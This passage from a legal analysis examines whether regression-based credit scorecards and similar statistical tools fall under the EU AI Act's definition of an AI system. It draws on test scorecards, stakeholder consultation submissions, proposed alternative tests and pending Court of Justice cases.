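| 3b | A structure based on similarity between cases | k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a case by its closest matches |
| 4 | The features in which the system represents its input | Deep neural networks, large language models |

The scale covers only systems that learn from data, so it doesn't show whether expert systems or chess programs meet the definition. It also doesn't determine where the legal threshold lies. Poretschkin considers level 0 certainly outside the definition and levels 3 and 4 inside it. Whether level 1 falls inside depends on paragraph 42. If the paragraph excludes regression models, the threshold lies above level 1, and level 2 is uncertain. If fitting numbers to data is enough to "derive" a model, the threshold lies at level 1.

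The lower threshold follows the words of Recital 12 more closely, but it would also cover a model that only predicts an average. A logistic regression with no inputs has only the constant b to fit, and training sets b so that the model predicts the average default rate for everyone. The Commission excludes simple prediction systems of this kind, and few people would call this one AI. Anyone who includes regression because the data determine some of its numbers therefore needs a further reason to exclude the average. One possible reason is that a regression with inputs learns a relationship between facts about a person and an outcome, while an average does not.

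### Two credit scorecards

To try out the scale, Poretschkin built two credit scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrower records, using 70% of the records for training and the rest for testing. The scorecards predict which borrowers will fall more than 90 days behind on a payment. Both leave out age and number of dependants for ethical reasons.

A scorecard divides each fact about a borrower into ranges, or bins, and gives points for each bin. Both versions use logistic regression to work out the points. They differ in how they arrive at the bins and choose which facts to use:

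- In the semi-automated version, a decision-tree algorithm sets the boundaries between bins, within limits that people specified. Another procedure adds the most useful remaining fact, again and again, until the improvement becomes too small.
- In the manual version, people study tables of default rates, set the boundaries themselves and keep the facts that separate good borrowers from bad ones well enough.

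The semi-automated scorecard reaches level 3a because the algorithm constructs the bins from data. The manual one stays at level 1 because the data only set the numbers in the regression. Poretschkin assigns each system the level of its most inferential component, so looking only at the final regression would give the wrong answer for the semi-automated scorecard. That scorecard stays at level 3a if an expert merges two similar bins, but its level can fall if experts replace the algorithm's boundaries with their own, because the binning then no longer counts.

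The results are very similar. For the number of payments between 30 and 59 days late, both methods produce the same three bins, and two or more late payments lower a borrower's score by 28 points on one scorecard and 29 on the other. But for monthly income, the algorithm makes eight bins and the people make five.

Poretschkin measures performance by average precision and by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The semi-automated scorecard scored 0.8517 and the manual one 0.8502, so out of every 10,000 pairs of a defaulter and a borrower who repaid, the semi-automated scorecard ranked about 15 more correctly.

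A test based on performance doesn't distinguish a system that constructed its own bins from one that didn't. Logistic regression with hand-made bins can perform almost as well as the level 3a scorecard, so if it counts as a "basic statistical learning rule", paragraph 49 might exclude both. If only averages count as basic, paragraph 49 excludes neither, because a model that gives everyone the same score has an AUROC of 0.5.

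The result also depends on the measure. Average precision, which is more informative when defaults are rare, was nearly 4% higher for the semi-automated scorecard (0.3737) than for the manual one (0.3602). Lenders also typically have more records and more facts about each borrower than this dataset contains, and automation might help more there. A performance test could then classify the same technique differently at two banks because they had different data.

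The people who set the manual scorecard's bins looked at default rates in the data, so the data influenced that scorecard's structure too, through their judgement. The scale treats the structure as human design. This matches Recital 12's focus on who defined the rules, but a weakness of the scale is that two nearly identical scorecards can have a different legal status depending on whether their developers set the bins by hand.

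### SPIDeRR

SPIDeRR, the questionnaire tool for rheumatic diseases, is a simpler case. It uses logistic regression. Researchers chose all its variables, such as joint pain, morning stiffness and fatigue, for their clinical relevance, and training then estimated a coefficient for each one. This is level 1 on Poretschkin's scale, though automatic variable selection would have placed it higher.

Villalobos-Quesada assessed it with the NAIS framework ("Navigating the AI System Definition under the AI Act"). The framework turns the seven elements of Article 3(1) into yes-or-no questions and asks for reasons for each answer. It covers autonomy and inference separately for development and deployment. It is meant to make the legal reasoning visible, not to calculate an answer.

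SPIDeRR inferred during development, because the computer derived the coefficients from patients' data, but it hardly infers at all in use, because the coefficients are fixed.

Villalobos-Quesada concludes that SPIDeRR may have only narrow inference capabilities but doesn't seem to match any of the Commission's excluded examples. One could give more weight to the use phase, since the Act regulates products that companies place on the market or put into service, but that is hard to reconcile with the Commission's position that an element need not be present in both phases. Villalobos-Quesada therefore doesn't classify the system definitively, and asks how to treat a system that infers but lacks autonomy and adaptiveness.

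Adaptiveness is optional and SPIDeRR probably has enough autonomy, so whether it is an AI system depends on inference. It probably is one if the Commission is right that inference during development is enough, and if Villalobos-Quesada is right that paragraph 42 covers only tools that speed up regression.

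## The dispute over how broad the definition should be

Companies and campaigners were arguing about regression before the European Commission wrote its Guidelines. From 13 November to 11 December 2024, the Commission ran a consultation on the definition and on the uses of AI that the Act bans. About 380 people and organisations answered. The Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, analysed the answers for the Commission in *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025).

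### What the consultation can show

Respondents rated from 1 to 10 how much each of the seven elements needed clarifying. Of these respondents, 142 gave "infers" a 10 and 125 gave "machine-based" a 1. Many also wanted autonomy and adaptiveness clarified, with 205 rating autonomy at 8 or above and 111 giving adaptiveness a 10. The most common rating for objectives, outputs and influence on environments was 1, which fits the legal analysis fairly well, since those elements exclude almost no software.

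The ratings don't represent public opinion. Industry organisations, AI providers and companies or bodies that use AI made up 47.2% of respondents (roughly 180), while ordinary citizens made up 5.74% (22). CEPS warns that the sample is heavily skewed. About 18% of respondents answered on behalf of several organisations, so the responses also carry very different weight.

A high rating also doesn't show whether a respondent wanted a narrower or broader definition, because someone could choose 10 out of fear that "infers" covered too much or that it covered too little.

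The written answers do favour one side, but the questionnaire influenced them. It asked for examples of software outside the definition but not inside it, and it named logistic regression as a method that had "triggered questions". CEPS then found that respondents frequently wanted to exclude logistic regression. CEPS gives no counts for the written answers, only words like "many" and "several", so the consultation can't be used to measure how many respondents held each view and is more useful as a collection of arguments.

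### The case for a narrow definition

AFME (2024), a trade body for banks and other financial firms, wanted linear regression, logistic regression and decision trees to count as basic data processing. It argued that people choose the data and assumptions, that the same input always gives the same output, and that the model stays fixed until people change it. It also said these techniques are transparent and easy to understand, so they don't raise the concerns about explainability that more advanced systems do.

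AAE, which represents Europe's actuaries, the specialists who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, similarly wanted the definition to exclude standard insurance tools. One is the chain ladder method, which estimates the final cost of claims. If last year's accidents have produced €10 million of claims so far, and in earlier years such totals grew by half before every claim was settled, the insurer plans for €15 million. The other tools included mortality tables, which list the chance of dying at each age, and generalised linear models, which insurers use to set prices.

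The chain ladder is close to the averages that the Commission excludes as simple prediction, and looking up a number in a mortality table is ordinary data processing. But insurers' pricing models are in the same uncertain position as banks' scorecards, because the logistic regression used in scorecards is also a generalised linear model.

If giving identical outputs for identical inputs showed a lack of autonomy, many systems that are uncontroversially AI would fall outside the Act. A neural network that recognises faces, for example, gives the same answer every time it receives the same photo once its weights are fixed. A lack of adaptiveness doesn't exclude a system either, because the definition makes adaptiveness optional. AFME seems to have recognised this, since it proposed replacing "may" with "does" in the phrase "may exhibit adaptiveness". That would mean amending the Act, which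 the Commission can't do through guidelines.

Transparency is a better reason for a narrower definition. With a scoring formula, a bank can show an applicant exactly how many points each late payment took off, which it can't easily do with a large neural network. But a transparent formula can still be unfair. If the bank's past decisions were biased, weights estimated from its records may reproduce the bias, and publishing the weights doesn't remove it. Many of the Act's duties should also be cheaper to meet with a transparent model, because its developer can document and explain it more easily. That weakens the claim that the duties would be a serious burden, though meeting them would still cost money.

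AAE also suggested that the law should apply only to systems that have a significant effect on their environment, and that advice to a human decision-maker might not be significant enough. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(1), which lists "recommendations" among the outputs of an AI system.

### The case for a broad definition

Access Now, a digital rights organisation, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which works to protect civic freedoms, take the opposite position in submissions that are both titled *Multi-stakeholder consultation for Commission guidelines* (2024). Long passages of the two submissions are identical, so they are better read as one argument than as two independent opinions.

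Both organisations argue that simple systems can harm people. Their example is SyRI, a system the Dutch government used to combine data about residents and look for possible benefits fraud. Using a simple method does not reduce the harm to someone wrongly flagged as a fraud risk.

Defenders of a narrow definition can answer that other laws deal with such systems. A Dutch court stopped the use of SyRI in 2020 because the legislation behind it violated the right to private life. But the court acted only after the government had used the system. The AI Act makes developers check high-risk systems before release, which human rights litigation rarely achieves.

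The organisations also warn that developers could exploit exclusions by relabelling their systems. They cite TREPAN, a method that builds a decision tree to imitate a trained neural network by querying it. A developer could train a network, convert it into rules and present the result as traditional software. The submissions describe the converted system as functionally equivalent to the network. The tree is usually an approximation, but a good approximation would be enough for this to work.

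On paper, Recital 12's exclusion for rules defined "solely" by people doesn't cover rules extracted from a neural network. That limit is hard to enforce because the finished rules don't show where they came from. TREPAN is a much stronger objection to AFME's proposal. If every decision tree counted as basic data processing, converting a neural network into a decision tree would take the system outside the Act even if the provider disclosed the conversion.

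Access Now proposes a presumption that all algorithmic and predictive systems are covered. ECNL adds that anyone claiming an exemption should have to prove it case by case, citing Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. That article sets conditions for limiting fundamental rights but doesn't cover who must prove whether a program is AI, so it gives the proposal little support. Non-binding guidelines would also be an odd place to create a legal presumption.

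Both submissions define inference as reaching a conclusion by "any valid reasoning method" and argue that no other definition is legally consistent. Under this definition, even a tax calculator would perform inference, because it reaches its conclusion by a valid method. Recital 12's exclusion of human-written rules would then apply to almost nothing.

### What it costs to be covered

The Commission responds to worries about breadth in paragraph 63 of the Guidelines, saying that the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act. Linklaters largely agrees, describing the Act as "inch wide; mile deep". It expects the sophisticated technology behind heavily regulated uses to be clearly AI in many cases, and considers the question of whether a system counts as AI "largely academic" for everything else.

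This argument is convincing for spell checkers, whose makers would have few obligations even if a court ruled that every spell checker was an AI system. It fails for credit scoring, which is heavily regulated but often done with simple technology. The Act also lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk, and AAE's generalised linear models are used for these tasks.

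Whether logistic regression counts as AI therefore matters a lot to a bank. If its scorecard is an AI system, the developer must manage risks, check data quality, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The Act exempts some systems on the high-risk list from these duties if they pose no significant risk, but not those that profile people, as a credit score does. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) puts the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk rules at 3% of annual worldwide turnover.

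The definition can also lead to too little regulation, because the bans, too, cover only AI systems. The bans have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to 7% of turnover. Suppose officials wrote a list of good and bad behaviour, and a program added up each resident's points and cut the benefits of those with low totals. This could be illegal social scoring if the program used a trained model, but it would probably fall outside the ban if the program used only rules that officials wrote themselves, even though residents would lose the same benefits. Paragraph 63 doesn't address this problem.

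Data protection law fills part of the gap. In *SCHUFA*, a judgment EU Law Radar discusses, a German credit agency calculated a probability score and passed it to a bank. The agency argued, in effect, that only the bank made a decision. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly on" it. That test depends on how people use the score, so it covers a hand-written formula as well as a neural network. But it doesn't impose the AI Act's testing and documentation duties.

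### Other ways to draw the line

Several proposals would replace or supplement the Commission's approach. The most developed comes from the European Law Institute, an association of European lawyers and legal scholars. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor, and Bernhard Nessler, an AI researcher, drafted it (European Law Institute, *ELI Submits a Response to the European Commission's Public Consultation*, 2024).

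The proposal assesses a system on three factors. The manual credit scorecard that Poretschkin built, which used logistic regression and about 105,000 training records, is a useful test:

- **Factor I is the amount of data or specialist knowledge that went into development.** The scorecard probably rates fairly high, since it relied on a large set of records and on people's judgement about where to set the bins.
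- **Factor II is the extent to which the system creates know-how during operation.** The scorecard creates none. It adds up points.
- **Factor III is how far the correct output is formally undetermined.** Groß (2025), in *Definition of AI system (Art. 3 AI Act)*, gives automated credit rating as an example of high indeterminacy, because no formula fixes how risky a person really is. A tax calculator is the counterexample, since each income has one correct tax bill. But Groß also asks whether the same input can produce different outputs, and on that question the scorecard rates low.

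The result is therefore high on one factor, zero on another and disputed on the third. Groß applies the approach to easy cases, such as ChatGPT, which rates high on all three factors, and a booking system with fixed business rules, which rates low on all three. These examples don't show how to weigh mixed results, which are the reason for having a new test.

Small differences in how the factors are worded can also change how a system rates. The European Law Institute's summary counts specialist knowledge towards Factor I, so a large medical expert system would rate high. Groß contrasts learning from data with following explicit rules, which would give the same system a low rating. Factor II has a similar problem. Groß treats a navigation system that avoids traffic jams as AI-like and one that finds the shortest route on a stored map as ordinary software. Both may run the same search algorithm,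 and the main difference is that one receives live traffic data.

The approach does have an advantage over the Guidelines. It treats being AI as a matter of degree and specifies which features count, so two people who disagree about a system can at least see where they disagree.

CEPS recommends considering a complexity threshold, so that only models with significant complexity and learning capabilities would count as AI. This fits Recital 12's contrast with "simpler" software, and complex models tend to be harder to check. But a threshold needs a measure of complexity. Counting a model's learned parameters would be easy, but developers could then design models to stay just below the limit. A threshold would also probably exclude many credit scorecards, so the Act would no longer cover much of credit scoring, which legislators deliberately listed as high-risk. Requiring learning would also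 exclude hand-built expert systems, which Recital 12 seems to include.

CEPS also recommends considering a system's effects on society as well as its technical characteristics. Access Now and ECNL do too, and would give the elements about outputs and influence more weight than the technical ones. An impact test would cover SyRI and the hand-written social scoring program. It would also cover the tax calculator, since tax bills affect nearly everyone, and the Act would become a law about automated decisions in general. There may be a good case for such a law, but legislators used the AI Act's definition to identify a kind of technology and its high-risk list to identify important uses of it. Judging impact at both stages would make the definition largely duplicate the list.

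The European Central Bank has asked for credit scoring by regression to be taken out of the high-risk category, which would leave the definition unchanged. Regression could then remain AI for other purposes, such as deciding who gets public benefits, and the bans would still apply to it. This is tidier than stretching paragraph 42 of the Guidelines to exclude regression everywhere. Whether it is a good idea depends more on how well existing banking and data protection rules protect borrowers than on the meaning of "infer".

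### Existing systems and official advice

Banks with older scorecards may have more time to comply than one would expect from the dispute. Under Article 111(2) of the Act as adopted in 2024, the rules cover a high-risk system released before 2 August 2026 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The 2024 text also required high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design did not change. The Act's bans apply to both old and new systems.

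Most high-risk duties were also due to begin on 2 August 2026, the cut-off for existing systems. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. If the cut-off moved with the duties, a scorecard that a bank introduces before December 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules as long as its design stays much the same.

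That leaves open what counts as a significant change. AAE points out that generalised linear models need manual recalibration, in which someone periodically re-estimates the weights from newer data. Routine recalibration probably doesn't alter a model's design, since the inputs and the formula stay the same, but adding a new source of data about applicants might.

Official advice on the definition is still limited. The Commission has promised to update the Guidelines, and Freshfields says updates could follow from practical experience, national interpretations or rulings by the Court of Justice. The Commission's May 2026 draft on high-risk systems still relied on the 2025 text. In Austria, companies can ask an AI Service Desk to explain the Guidelines, though it can't resolve their contradictions. The *FAQ* from RTR, the country's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, describes the desk as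 a contact point and information hub.

### The Bulgarian cases

The Sofia District Court has sent the Court of Justice three requests that involve the AI Act. The two larger ones, C-806/24 and C-245/25, include no question about the meaning of Article 3(1).

In C-806/24, the dispute over a phone company's invoices, the Sofia court asked 17 questions. In the Court of Justice of the EU's list of them, several cite "Article 3(1)" of two consumer protection directives, not of the AI Act. Many of the questions have nothing to do with AI. One is whether the company could base its compensation for early termination on the standard monthly fee when the customer had signed up at a lower promotional price.

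The questions about the Act mostly concern the right to an explanation in Article 86. That right covers only decisions based on certain high-risk systems, and phone billing isn't on the high-risk list, so the Court could reject the customer's argument without deciding whether the billing software is AI. In May 2026, Smith still treated the case as undecided.

C-502/25, which the Sofia court sent in July 2025, involves the same company and customer. The Court of Justice rejected the request on 18 December 2025 for lack of information, as Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026) records. The Court was enforcing the rule that a national court must explain why it needs an answer and how the EU rules relate to national law, so the rejection does not show how it interprets the Act.

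Case C-245/25 offers a better opportunity. In a dispute between two insurers, a court expert used software to prepare a report on which the judgment may depend. The first of the case's ten questions is whether "high-risk AI system" includes a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". EU Law Radar still listed the case as pending in August 2026.

The "or" in that question matters because many programs generate automated outcomes without being AI. The Court could point out that a program must meet the definition in Article 3(1) before it can be high-risk, and explain what that definition requires. MLex reports that the software simulates a road accident. If it does so only by applying laws of motion that programmers wrote into it, it looks much more like traditional software than like a system that infers.

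The Court also has easier ways to resolve the case. It could hold that software used by an expert isn't software used by a judicial authority, or that the Sofia court asked too early about provisions that didn't yet apply. The timing objection is weaker for the definition of an AI system, which has applied since 2 February 2025, but the Sofia court didn't ask about that definition.
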